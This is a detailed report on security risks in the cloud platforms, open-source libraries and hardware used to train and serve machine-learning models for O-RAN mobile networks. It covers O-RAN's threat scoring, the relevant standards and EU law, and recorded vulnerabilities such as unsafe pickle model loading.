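# Security of the cloud platforms, libraries and hardware used to train machine-learning models for communication networks

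## How network models are trained, and on what

Mobile operators increasingly use machine-learning models to steer traffic between cells, predict the service quality a phone will get, put idle equipment to sleep and classify interference. Engineers build these models much as they would any other model, with open-source libraries, on cloud platforms or their own servers. The hardware is a mix of graphics processors, edge servers and phones. Telecom companies wrote little of this software and made few of the chips. A flaw in the software or chips can affect the model, and the network then acts on the model's output.

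A training pipeline is the chain of software that collects data, trains a model, stores it and delivers it for use. It produces a model file, which holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned) and any code or settings packaged with them. Propagation is the path by which a flaw in a library, platform or chip changes, exposes or disables a model. Many such flaws have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, but badly configured servers and stolen passwords do not.

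### The network and its controllers

A phone connects by radio to a base station, which serves one or more areas called cells. The base stations make up the radio access network, or RAN. The RAN connects to the core network, which authenticates subscribers, tracks their sessions and passes their traffic to the internet.

A single vendor used to supply the whole base station, and the algorithms that tuned it ran inside that vendor's software. The O-RAN Alliance, which five operators founded in 2018, publishes specifications that split the base station into parts with open interfaces, so operators can buy them from different companies. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Hao Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout in which a radio unit at the antenna handles the radio signal. A distributed unit does the heavier signal processing and decides which phone gets which slot of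 airtime. A central unit runs the upper protocol layers and connects to the core network.

A management layer called Service Management and Orchestration (SMO) sits above the base stations, along with the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), the software that steers the radio network. O-RAN specifies two RICs. The non-real-time RIC is part of the SMO and works over seconds or longer, using measurement histories from many cells. The near-real-time RIC acts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second on fresh measurements from individual cells and phones. Applications on the non-real-time RIC are called rApps, and those on the near-real-time RIC are called xApps. Either may contain a model, and either may come from a company that makes neither the RIC nor the base station. Operators wanted third-party applications because they could previously set a performance target but had little say in how the base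 station met it. However, this means they now run third-party code in the part of the network that controls the radio.

All this software runs on the O-Cloud, which consists of the servers, accelerators, operating systems and containers that host O-RAN functions. Accelerators are chips that speed up training, radio processing or inference (running a trained model). They include FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and GPUs. A container is a packaged program that shares the host's operating-system kernel and relies on software to isolate it from other programs on the machine. A flaw in the kernel can therefore expose every tenant, meaning every customer or workload that shares the server.

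Traffic steering uses both controllers. An rApp computes a load-balancing policy from performance trends across cells, and an xApp applies that policy to current radio measurements when it picks the cell to take over a phone. Energy saving can use a slower control loop. Catalan-Cid, Pueyo and colleagues (2026), in *Demo*, put the radio access network's share of a 5G system's energy use above 70%. For the BeGREEN project, they designed an rApp that switches cells off when a model expects very little traffic, so a forecast that is too low can shut down a cell people still need. They were evaluating XGBoost, an open-source library for decision-tree models, on data from an operator in Spain.

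Other models work closer to the radio signal. Huang, Wen and Li (2025), in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, list beam management (aiming the antenna's beam at a phone), feedback on the radio channel's state, positioning and movement prediction as uses. The survey *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) adds attack and anomaly detection, so some of the models are part of the network's own defences. The core network also has an analytics function, the NWDAF, which 3GPP, the mobile standards body, adopted in 2017. Designers can split it into one part that produces analytics and another that trains models, according to the survey *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026).

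The specifications are still growing. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) completed its Release 5 in June 2026, with new services for developing and training models. Its *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* includes a document that defines a model-management service over A1, the link between the two RICs. Its *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* includes version 17 of the general architecture document. Each new service of this kind is useful to operators but adds another place where a model, or an instruction about a model, passes from one supplier's software to another's.

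### One model, from cell to application

AIMLFW is the O-RAN Software Community's open-source framework for training and deploying network models. The O-RAN Alliance and the Linux Foundation set up the community. The community became a formal project of the foundation's networking arm in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Networking Welcomes O-RAN Software Community as Formal Project* (2026).

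Operators may well use a framework other than AIMLFW. Catalan-Cid and colleagues chose MLRun, and Čop, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2024), in *An Overview and Solution for Democratizing AI Workflows at the Network Edge*, built their own, which completed workflows up to 73% faster than AIMLFW on larger datasets. But Čop and colleagues also compared O-RAN's workflow with ordinary machine-learning pipelines in the cloud and found similar components in both. Flaws in general machine-learning software matter here largely because the network pipelines have much the same stages and often use the same packages.

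The current AIMLFW release is M, version 5.0.0, dated 17 December 2025, which is the latest in the O-RAN Software Community's *Release-Notes* (2022). The community's *M-Release* page lists M as complete and work on N as continuing. Its *N-Release* page still describes N as in incubation, and the AIMLFW containers listed there are numbered 4.0.0, the version number of the L release of July 2025. The installation instructions are older than the release notes. The version history in the public copy of the *Installation Guide* (2022) ends in December 2023, at the I release, and a later copy on a separate community server covers the K release.

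The gap is itself a small security problem, because old instructions tend to install old packages, along with any flaws people have found in them since. Someone who follows the public guide serves models with version 2.5.1 of the TensorFlow runtime, while the O-RAN Software Community's *Meeting notes* for November 2025 record that the developers had finished validating version 2.17.1 for training.

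The guide's worked example is a model of service quality. Its inputs are the number of bytes a cell sends to phones and the number it receives from them in each interval. The sample registration lists the same two quantities as the output, so in effect the model forecasts traffic volume as a proxy for quality.

In a live network, the counts go from the base station through the non-real-time RIC's data service into InfluxDB, an open-source time-series database. For people without a network, the guide provides a script that reads a file of sample cell reports, gives the rows new timestamps ten milliseconds apart and writes them to the database. The script needs only an access token, and the guide's instructions use the administrator's. The rows don't record whether their data was measured or invented. For the standalone database, InfluxDB comes as a package from Bitnami, a firm that packages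 other people's open-source software, so the operator trusts Bitnami as well as the database's developers.

The user then defines a feature group, which consists of a named selection of columns, the database's address and its access token. AIMLFW's data-extraction component copies those columns into Cassandra, another open-source database, and the training code reads them from there.

Next the user registers the model under a name and version number and loads the training pipeline, which AIMLFW does not ship ready for use. To load it, the user opens a Jupyter notebook (a web page that holds runnable code) and runs everything in it. This registers the pipeline with Kubeflow, the open-source platform that runs the training job. Kubeflow is a family of projects, with separate ones for data preparation, notebooks, large-scale training, tuning and model storage. It runs on Kubernetes, which starts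 and supervises containers across a group of servers. Each step of a pipeline runs as a single container, according to Red Hat Scholars' *Working with Kubeflow Pipelines*.

AIMLFW manages the training job, but a library, in this example TensorFlow, does the training. The O-RAN Software Community's *New usecase* page documents another case, in which the user writes a TensorFlow script in the notebook to forecast traffic, and the script becomes part of the pipeline. Whoever wrote the notebook may therefore have the most influence over a network model. Since the L release, the developers have also been breaking the service-quality pipeline into reusable components for extracting features, training, storing the model and storing its metrics. This saves work, but one bad component would affect every model that depends on it.

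When training finishes, the framework packs the model into an archive, Model.zip, and gives it a download address. The guide's sample command fetches the archive over unencrypted HTTP without a password, which is normal in a demonstration but would be risky in a live network. Models should be registered before they are stored, but in September 2025 the developers were still fixing a bug that let the model-management service accept unregistered models. Retraining starts from the stored model and raises its version from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0, so some of the corruption in a damaged file could carry over to later versions.

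KServe, an open-source server for models, then loads the archive from its address and answers requests. The guide's test request contains ten pairs of numbers, and KServe returns a forecast. Čop and colleagues write that the model can sit inside an xApp's own container or stay a separate file that an inference platform in the xApp loads. An xApp that steers traffic could use the forecast to move phones away from a cell where the model predicts trouble. No human checks the move, because the near-real-time RIC has at most a second to act.

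| Step | Library or platform | Hardware | Parties the operator trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell counts bytes | Base-station software, the non-real-time RIC's data service | Cell-site and regional servers | Base-station vendor, RIC supplier |
| Measurements go into storage | InfluxDB | Database server | InfluxDB's developers, Bitnami, every holder of the token |
| The feature group selects columns | AIMLFW data extraction, Cassandra | Training server | O-RAN Software Community, Cassandra's developers |
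| The training job runs | Kubeflow, TensorFlow | Training server, with or without GPUs | Author of the notebook, maintainers of both projects and of the packages they need, any cloud provider |
| The model goes into the store | AIMLFW model management | Storage server | O-RAN Software Community, storage administrators |
| KServe serves the model | KServe, TensorFlow runtime | Inference server, central or at the edge | Maintainers of KServe and the runtime |
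| The application acts | xApp on the near-real-time RIC | Edge or regional server | xApp developer, RIC supplier |

Every AIMLFW step in the table runs on Kubernetes and the Linux kernel, so whoever controls the cluster controls those steps. For the N release, the community aims to run AIMLFW, the SMO and the non-real-time RIC in a single Kubernetes cluster. This would simplify testing, but in a real deployment it could also let an attacker with one stolen administrator account reach both the training software and network management.

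### Why the hardware is mixed

The example needs only ordinary hardware. AIMLFW's stated minimum is an Ubuntu server with 16 processor cores, 32 GB of memory, 60 GB of disk and no GPU. In the public guide, the running model is allocated a tenth of a core. Other chips are used for larger models or faster decisions.

Training is usually not urgent, so operators can run it wherever computing power is plentiful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, assigns offline training to central sites for that reason. In *AI-RAN* (2025), Kundu, Lin and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA likewise expect large models to be trained offline in the cloud, with training on live data done at the edge of the network, close to users. If an outside provider owns the cloud, the operator shares it with many other tenants and can see little of the underlying machine.

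Chih-Lin I and colleagues note that some of the radio processing in a base station's distributed unit must finish in less than a millisecond. Base stations therefore use accelerators, which can be GPUs, FPGAs, digital signal processors, or ASICs (chips that do one fixed job). In one design, the main processor sends the accelerator a single task, such as error correction, and gets the result back. In another, the accelerator carries out the whole upper part of the signal processing. O-RAN defines a common software interface to all of these chips, but each still needs its own driver, which is privileged code that usually comes from the chip's maker.

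Edge servers fall between the data centre and the cell site, and they vary in size and processor type. AIMLFW had an open problem with installation on Arm processors through the summer of 2025.

Phones are involved because they hold data that the network lacks and because some models are now split between the phone and the network. For channel feedback, a phone can use one half of a model to compress its report on the radio channel, and the base station can use the other half to reconstruct the report. Half of such a model runs on a device that the operator neither owns nor maintains. Huang and colleagues trace the standards from the NWDAF in 3GPP's Release 16 to these two-sided models in Release 20. Phones can also help train models through federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send only model updates to be combined.

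A single model may be trained on a rented GPU, stored on a server and run on an accelerator at a cell site. Each of these machines has its own firmware and drivers, and one may lack a protection that another has.

AI-RAN puts base-station processing and AI work on the same accelerated servers. The term is easily confused with "AI for RAN", which means any use of machine learning to run the radio network and includes all the models described so far. In the strict sense, AI-RAN is the programme of the AI-RAN Alliance, an industry group that operators, suppliers and research institutions formed in February 2024. The programme covers AI for RAN but adds server sharing, which changes the security risks.

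The argument for sharing hardware between radio and AI work is economic. Kundu and colleagues cite an average utilisation of 30–40% for hardware that runs only radio work, and nearly 100% when AI jobs fill the gaps. These figures describe one company's orchestration product, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so they are best read as sales claims. It is still plausible that sharing raises utilisation, since traffic falls at night while the equipment stays on. A base station that once had dedicated hardware would share a GPU with other tenants' AI jobs, and its security would depend partly on how well the operator divides the GPU between them.

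It is uncertain how soon this will matter. In March 2026 no operator had announced a commercial deployment, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AI-RAN Reality Check* (2026), and Nokia, the only major vendor adapting its base-station software to GPUs, did not expect to be commercially ready until late in the year. Operators have run trials of both GPU-based radio processing and shared servers, but for now the risks of sharing apply mostly to a planned design.

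### Six routes from a flaw to the network

A flaw anywhere in this chain can do harm by one or more of six routes. The service-quality model offers an instance of each.

- Altered data: the model learns from false or corrupted measurements. Somebody with the InfluxDB token could write low byte counts for one busy cell, and the model would learn to expect little traffic there. Poisoning is the usual word for corrupting training data or training updates in this way.
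- Altered training code: the measurements are sound, but the program that learns from them is not. A tampered notebook could plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, here perhaps an odd sequence of byte counts.
- Altered stored weights: training goes well and somebody changes the result afterwards, for instance by swapping Model.zip before KServe loads it.
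- Altered computation: the file in the store is intact, but the running copy goes wrong. A faulty library could do this, and so could flipped bits in the memory of the server that runs KServe.
- Theft: another tenant on the training server copies the model, or the byte counts, which show when and where people use the network.
- Loss of service: the pipeline or the model stops. This needs no attacker. In the autumn of 2025 AIMLFW's developers had to repair failed installations of Cassandra and InfluxDB, and to work around a source of installation packages that had become unavailable.

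These routes need different defences. A digital signature on Model.zip would expose a swap in the store if KServe checked it. It would not stop false byte counts, because the pipeline would sign the poisoned model too, and it would not catch a flipped bit, which happens after the check. Operators would notice a dead service within minutes, but they would have no reason to suspect that a model had been stolen, because it would keep working normally.

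A single flaw can also allow several kinds of attack. An intruder with administrator rights on the Kubernetes cluster could rewrite the measurements, replace the training container, copy the model and shut down the system. A leaked database token gives access only to the measurements, but that may be enough to mislead the model about a single cell.

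## Threat models and standards: what they list and how they rank it

The six routes above form a rough threat model, an account of how somebody could attack a system and how much each attack would matter. To make a full one, analysts list the assets (anything worth protecting, such as a database, a model file or an encryption key) and the interfaces through which an attacker could reach them. They decide which attackers to consider, from strangers on the internet to employees with passwords, and write down what each could do. Then they score every threat for likelihood and impact, mainly so that engineers know which to address first.

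The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security working group, WG11, lists and scores threats to O-RAN in *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025). The scores below come from version 5, which WG11 finished in December 2024. The method follows ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information-security risk. Once a threat has a score, an operator can add a control, stop the risky activity, share the risk (by buying insurance, for example) or accept it. WG11 also draws on Microsoft's STRIDE scheme, which sorts threats into types such as spoofing, tampering and denial of service.

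WG11 left phones, the core network and edge-computing platforms out of its scope. Its threat list therefore doesn't cover the phone's half of a model split between phone and base station, or a model that the core network's analytics function trains. WG11 assumed that administrators are trustworthy and well trained, but it also adopted zero trust, a security approach that assumes an attacker may already be inside the network. These assumptions are compatible because an attacker could get in with a password that an honest administrator lost.

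### Scoring one threat

In "black-box data poisoning", one of WG11's entries on model training, an attacker who controls a source of training data feeds false records to the model. The attacker needs to know only the model's inputs and outputs, not its algorithm. The false byte counts in the service-quality example would be an attack of this kind.

WG11 scores severity and likelihood from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies them. A product of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. WG11 rated black-box poisoning a high risk, with a product of 6. It scored severity 3 because the attack would cause a major change in the model's behaviour, and likelihood 2 because the attack takes some skill.

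An operator could reasonably get a different answer from the same definitions. High severity means a complete change in how the system normally works, while medium means a change to some of its functions. A bad forecast for one cell looks more like medium. WG11 defines an attack as unlikely if the attacker first needs administrator rights, and the AIMLFW guide uses the administrator's token. Multiplying severity by likelihood then gives 2 × 1 = 2, a low risk. If the database accepts connections from the internet, the token has leaked and the model serves a whole region, the score is instead 3 × 3 = 9.

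WG11 expects this and tells operators to redo the analysis for their own use and deployment. *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation* (2025) provides a tool for doing so, which assesses the risk of attacks on one use of machine learning at a time.

WG11 judges likelihood by the access and skill an attacker needs, how many interfaces are exposed, how well a community maintains an open-source component, and whether O-RAN has a requirement against the threat. No part of the score counts actual attacks, so a threat can score high even if nobody has ever tried it, and many of the listed threats have not been tested in experiments. An attack that works every time can score low because few people are in a position to attempt it. The score can also fall when WG11 publishes a new requirement, before any supplier has implemented it.

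The scores are also inconsistent. WG11 rated vulnerable third-party libraries in AI systems a medium risk, but it rated known vulnerabilities and untrusted libraries in open-source code in general a high risk. TensorFlow would fall under both entries. Another entry, in which an attacker inserts or modifies training samples, describes nearly the same attack as black-box poisoning but has a medium score, because the scorers thought it required "high sophistication" rather than "sophistication".

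A larger problem is that WG11 did not apply its own zero-trust rule to 20 of its AI threats. The rule sets a minimum likelihood of medium, because attackers may already be inside, but WG11 rated the likelihood of these threats as low. Applying the minimum would have raised all 20 from medium to high risk. Klement, Brighente and colleagues (2026) complain that vulnerability assessment for O-RAN often relies on manual, subjective work and produces inconsistent results, and these entries support that criticism. The scores are good enough for deciding what to look at first, but small differences between them mean very little.

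### Models, the O-Cloud and the two controllers

Version 5 lists 37 threats to AI and machine learning, of which WG11 rated 17 high and 20 medium. WG11 also scored 45 risks for the O-Cloud, some of them variants of a single threat, and rated 39 high and 6 medium. The O-RAN ALLIANCE published version 9 in July 2026, but its announcement gives no totals.

| What could happen | Severity | Likelihood | Risk |
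|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker feeds false data into training | High | Medium | 6, high |
| An attacker alters a trained model's parameters file | High | Medium | 6, high |
| An AI system uses a library with a flaw or backdoor | High | Low | 3, medium |
| Developers use open-source code with known flaws | High | High | 9, high |
| Somebody tampers with a GPU, FPGA or other AI chip | High | Low | 3, medium |
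| A program breaks out of its container | High | High | 9, high |
| Malicious memory access through an accelerator discloses data | High | High | 9, high |

The O-Cloud's high risk scores partly reflect unfinished specifications, so they do not show that the O-Cloud is more dangerous than the models. For the O-Cloud, WG11 let the lack of a written requirement raise both the severity and the likelihood of a risk, and many of those requirements did not exist at the end of 2024. All eleven risks to the acceleration layer, the common software interface to accelerators, scored high for this reason.

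The AI threats cover most of the six routes. They also include model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and inferring a model's structure from the energy and time it uses. Only three of the 37 AI threats concern availability, whereas *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces* attributes 60% of all the risks found in O-RAN by 2024 to denial of service or poor performance. Most of the other AI threats would leave the network running, so an operator might take a long time to notice them.

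WG11's main concern in the O-Cloud is programs that share a machine. A malicious container might escape and take over the host, read data that an earlier program left in memory, or infer another program's encryption keys from how the two compete for hardware. WG11 also considered a trusted container running on trusted software on an untrusted server. Nothing the operator installs can fully compensate for an untrusted server, which is a problem for anyone who trains on rented machines.

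WG11 gave both RICs the top score, 9, for the threat of someone exploiting insecure design or missing protections, but the consequences differ. The non-real-time RIC may share the SMO with stored training data and models, so an insider there could corrupt a model at its source. An attacker who altered the policies on the A1 link could misdirect the near-real-time RIC without changing any model. At the end of 2024, WG11 noted that O-RAN had no security measures for admitting xApps or rApps to a network and no framework for testing them.

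Much of this has since changed. *The O-RAN ALLIANCE Security Work Group Continues to Advance O-RAN Security* (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026) lists encryption and authentication for all links to and from the RICs. Suppliers must sign their applications, and the SMO must check the signatures. The O-Cloud has new requirements on container isolation, software integrity and accelerators. WG11 also planned to revise its risk scores to match, so some of the high scores from 2024 are probably out of date, at least as far as the specifications go.

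### Libraries, chips and models from outside

WG11's main rule for libraries is that every delivery of O-RAN software must include a signed SBOM, a list of the software's components. Suppliers must also document known vulnerabilities in their operating systems and applications. An operator could use the SBOM to check which version of TensorFlow an rApp contains. The SBOM wouldn't fix a newly published flaw, but the operator could use it to find the affected applications in minutes instead of asking each supplier.

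The rules for hardware are less complete. In its 2026 update, WG11 named the acceleration layer and supply-chain protection among the areas that still needed specifications. In July 2026 it added authentication and authorisation for the interface that manages accelerators. These controls help prevent unauthorised users from reconfiguring a GPU or FPGA, but they would not reveal a backdoor built into the chip.

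Operators can also start from a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own data, which is called transfer learning. WG11 warns that poisoned data or a hidden trigger in the original model can carry over into the new one. It rated the poisoned data a high risk and the trigger a medium one, again because it thought the trigger took more skill.

WG11 lists mandatory AI controls for all these threats under 14 headings. Some are familiar from ordinary security, such as checking a model's integrity and controlling who can use it. Others are machine-learning techniques, including adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading inputs), differential privacy (adding noise so that a model reveals less about individual records) and model ensembles (combining several models' answers). At least in WG11's summary, the headings don't specify how robust a model must be or how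 much accuracy an operator should give up for privacy. It is also hard to see what "model splitting" would do for a small model that forecasts byte counts. Experiments can partly settle whether such controls work.

In *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025) argue that the 3GPP and O-RAN standards protect individual components reasonably well but lack a way to verify trust across a network with many suppliers. They see gaps in how operators buy and admit outside applications and models, and in how precisely operators limit what each may do. They also fault an earlier survey for ignoring the evidence an operator would need to check an opaque model, including reproducible builds, benchmark datasets and records of how the supplier trained the model.

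The July 2026 documents address some of this. WG11 tied certain AI threats more closely to the assets they affect, began to record residual risk (the risk that remains once the security requirements apply), and tightened the rules against unauthorised software installation. Another working group described how software packages enter the SMO and how the operator tracks which are in use. These changes should make it harder to get a bad package into a network. The announcement mentions no requirement to show how a model was trained, so a supplier could still deliver a correctly signed model with a backdoor.

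### What 3GPP, ETSI and NIST add

WG11 takes 3GPP's security requirements as given and adds to them. 3GPP's standards mostly govern exchanges between parts of the network, so they cover little about the server on which a model trains. In June 2022, as part of Release 18, 3GPP began its *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) for the radio access network. *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025), an internet draft that surveys 3GPP's AI work, still said in May 2025 that the security and privacy issues of the new applications "need to be identified".

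ETSI, the European telecom standards body, publishes O-RAN documents under its own name. WG11 treats this as a sign that its specifications are mature. But ETSI takes the documents "as is", with no warranty of accuracy, and its editions can be well out of date. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment*, published in June 2025, is version 3, from March 2024. Its section on machine-learning threats is about one page long, compared with about nine in version 5. An operator that asked suppliers to address the ETSI edition would miss most of the AI threats listed in version 5.

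ETSI's separate baseline for AI security, TS 104 223 (2025), is more useful for securing training. Developers who follow it keep dedicated environments for development and model tuning, and justify in writing any use of poorly documented models or components. It applies to AI in general and was not written specifically for RICs or base stations.

WG11 takes its zero-trust principles from NIST, the US standards agency. They apply to any computer system and don't mention training in particular. NIST does cover training in SP 800-218A (2024), where it advises developers to check data for signs of poisoning before training on it and to protect model weights from unauthorised changes. NIST wrote that document for generative AI and large foundation models, but most of the advice would also suit a traffic-forecasting model. The ETSI baseline and SP 800-218A are probably a better starting point for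 a team that runs a training pipeline than anything specific to telecoms. WG11 is stronger on what happens after the model reaches the network.

### What the law requires now

None of these documents is law. WG11 reclassified its threat model from a specification to a technical report because it contains no requirements. The controls that WG11 calls mandatory bind suppliers that claim to meet the O-RAN specifications or whose contract with an operator requires them.

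The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers digitally connected hardware and software that companies sell, which would include most accelerators and commercial xApps. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main duties begin, they will also have to design products securely, keep an SBOM and supply security updates. Volunteers who give away a library are mostly exempt, but a company that builds the library into a product must check it with due care.

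A different EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which is applied through national legislation, requires operators to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents. Both laws could apply to a compromised training server, with the supplier reporting the flaw and the operator reporting the disruption.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which can include public mobile networks. The duties for such systems include protection against data and model poisoning. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026). Many network models may never qualify as high-risk, because the category is meant for components that protect people, property or the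 infrastructure itself. A model that balances traffic for speed probably isn't such a component, but one that switches off cells is harder to classify, since people may need those cells for emergency calls.

With several suppliers, it can also be unclear who must do what. *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability* warns that risks can be missed when suppliers use different frameworks to test security, and proposes a chart that assigns responsibility for each risk. Assigning responsibility seems well worth doing for a poisoned model, because the library's developers, the rApp's supplier, the cloud provider and the operator could each plausibly blame another.

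### Does openness help?

The operators behind the Open RAN MoU (2022) argued that open interfaces would let them choose the products that suit them and use a wider range of suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance argues that openness also helps security, because operators can collect security logs from every O-RAN component and outside testers can check products against published requirements. With a closed base station, the operator largely has to rely on the vendor's assurances. Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, note that operators can also isolate or patch one component without replacing the whole system, and can install their own models to detect attacks.

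Government reviewers have been more wary. The EU's NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together national cybersecurity authorities, warned in 2022 that Open RAN would give attackers more entry points and raise the risk of misconfiguration, but accepted that open interfaces could improve visibility. In their *Open RAN Security Report* of May 2023, the governments of Australia, India, Japan and the United States listed AI model poisoning as an open challenge.

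WG11 itself wrote that O-RAN's attack surface "expands considerably", and Liang and Zhang agree that open interfaces enlarge it. The two sides disagree over whether better visibility and faster repair make up for this, which depends a lot on the operator. A large operator with a security team can read the logs and test what it buys, but a small one may get the extra interfaces with little of the benefit.

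The argument is a bit different for training pipelines. A closed base station may well contain models built with the same open-source libraries, so closing the interfaces wouldn't remove the libraries' flaws, only make them harder for the operator to see. But every new rApp supplier brings its own training servers, notebooks and packages, and open interfaces between base-station parts don't let the operator inspect them.

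Independent checks could narrow that gap, but they don't yet cover this part of the network. The O-RAN Alliance's first security certificate, introduced in July 2026, covers only the radio unit at the antenna. WG11 also plans assurance specifications for the distributed unit and the SMO, and the SMO specification would matter most for trained models.

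## Recorded flaws in machine-learning libraries and radio network software

WG11 gave its top risk score to open-source code with known flaws, but its method doesn't involve counting the flaws. Several research groups have counted them, mostly in machine-learning libraries and in one case in O-RAN software. A high count can mean that a project is badly written or that people have searched it thoroughly. For most of these projects, thorough searching is a large part of the explanation.

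### Who counted, and what they found

In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) audited early versions of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks for building and training neural networks. They found dozens of flaws. The 15 that received CVE numbers were all in software the frameworks relied on, such as OpenCV, which handles images, and NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. For 12 of them, the likely result was a crash or a frozen program. For example, a crafted sound file could send NumPy into an endless loop and hang a sample sound classifier.

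In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted 3,049 vulnerabilities in five projects up to January 2023. They searched the projects' code changes for words such as "overflow", "crash" and "validation", and two of the researchers classified the results by hand. Their definition of a vulnerability was broad enough to include PyTorch running out of memory on a machine with mismatched GPUs, which many engineers would call a bug but not a security flaw. They traced 950 of the vulnerabilities to poor control of memory and other resources, and 418 to faulty arithmetic, such as dividing by zero.

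Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, examined 854 machine-learning repositories and found the most vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, OpenCV and Notebook. Notebook is the software behind Jupyter notebooks, through which AIMLFW's users load their training pipelines.

*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists CVEs for several popular projects, including Triton, NVIDIA's server for running trained models.

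| Project | CVEs by January 2023 (Lai and colleagues) | Flaws in the code history by January 2023 (Lai and colleagues) | CVEs by August 2026 (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 407 | 2,154 | 439 |
| PyTorch | 1 | 217 | 18 |
| OpenCV | 35 | 563 | Not counted |
| Keras | 0 | 45 | Not counted |
| Caffe | 0 | 70 | Not counted |
| Triton | Not counted | Not counted | 7 |

TensorFlow has 24 times as many CVEs as PyTorch, although PyTorch has more code. TensorFlow is very unlikely to be 24 times as dangerous. Google audited it systematically, and it was the only one of the five projects Lai and colleagues studied that published its own security advisories. PyTorch's developers had fixed many flaws by 2023, but almost none had an official record. An operator who chose between the two frameworks by CVE count would reject TensorFlow because more of its flaws were reported.

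Shi and colleagues did not count Kubeflow or KServe, which AIMLFW uses, or MLflow and Ray, which other pipelines use. The vulnerability tracker vuln.today lists a flaw in Ray, which spreads training over many machines. Up to version 2.53.0, Ray's control panel did not require a password for deletions, so anyone on the same network could cancel training jobs or shut down models that were running. vuln.today also lists a flaw in MLflow, which keeps track of training runs and stores the resulting models. Before version 3.1.0, MLflow failed to check the path of some requests it passed on, so an attacker might have used it to reach other machines. Both flaws have medium severity scores, just under 6 out of 10, but a stopped traffic-steering model could matter more to a mobile operator than the score suggests.

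Wider counts are less reliable. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, found 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 in 2025. They classed 1,624 as flaws in machine-learning frameworks and 3,127 as flaws in GPU drivers and other AI hardware, with some overlap. They selected the entries by keyword and had a language model check them. Their company, Trend Micro, which sells security products, gives a total of 2,986 elsewhere, so the total depends heavily on what counts as AI. The growth is probably real, but audits can distort it. Girnus and colleagues attribute a jump from 194 CVEs in 2020 to 539 in 2021 to the TensorFlow audit.

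### Memory errors in native code

People usually write models in Python, but the frameworks do the heavy arithmetic in C++ because it is faster. In Lai and colleagues' data, TensorFlow had about 2.3 million lines of C and C++, more than three times its number of Python lines.

In C++, the programmer has to make sure that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. Suppose a program reserves space for 256 colours and then opens an image whose header specifies 1,000. Unless the program checks that number, it copies the extra colours over whatever comes next in memory. Xiao and colleagues found almost exactly this flaw in OpenCV's reader for BMP images. Other memory errors include reading past the end of the reserved space, which can expose data, and using memory after the program has released it.

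The usual result is a crash, but a skilled attacker can sometimes choose what gets overwritten. Xiao and colleagues used a crafted image to take control of a machine running one of Caffe's sample programs. They also described, but didn't demonstrate, an OpenCV flaw that could let an attacker overwrite a classifier's answer. In a network, overwriting an answer this way would be an example of the altered-computation route.

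Testers find many of these errors by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing works well on code that reads files and messages. Xiao and colleagues found it less suited to the model itself, because fuzzers normally look for inputs that reach new code, and nearly every image passes through the same layers in the same order.

### Model files that run code

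Girnus and colleagues report that memory errors are the most common flaws in GPU drivers, while unsafe loading and code injection are more common in machine-learning frameworks. Some model files can run code when they are loaded. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include calls to Python functions. Loading the file runs these instructions with the user's access rights. On AIMLFW's training server, code in a malicious file could read the database token and then change the training data.

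Pickle is designed to work this way, so PyTorch's developers added an option called "weights_only", which restricts loading to arrays of numbers and a short list of other permitted types. The option has been on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. In earlier versions, programmers had to turn it on themselves.

In 2025 researchers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier versions that let a crafted file run code even in restricted mode. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The people most at risk were probably those who followed the advice to use restricted mode, because they had good reason to think they could safely open files from strangers.

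Keras, another framework, has a similar safe mode with similar flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites two, CVE-2025-1550 and CVE-2025-8747, that let a crafted file run code despite safe mode. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a search of the CVE catalogue that found eight Keras and PyTorch flaws an attacker could exploit through a malicious model. Seven are in Keras and take effect when the model loads. The eighth, in PyTorch, takes effect when the model makes a prediction, so a scanner that watches only loading would miss it.

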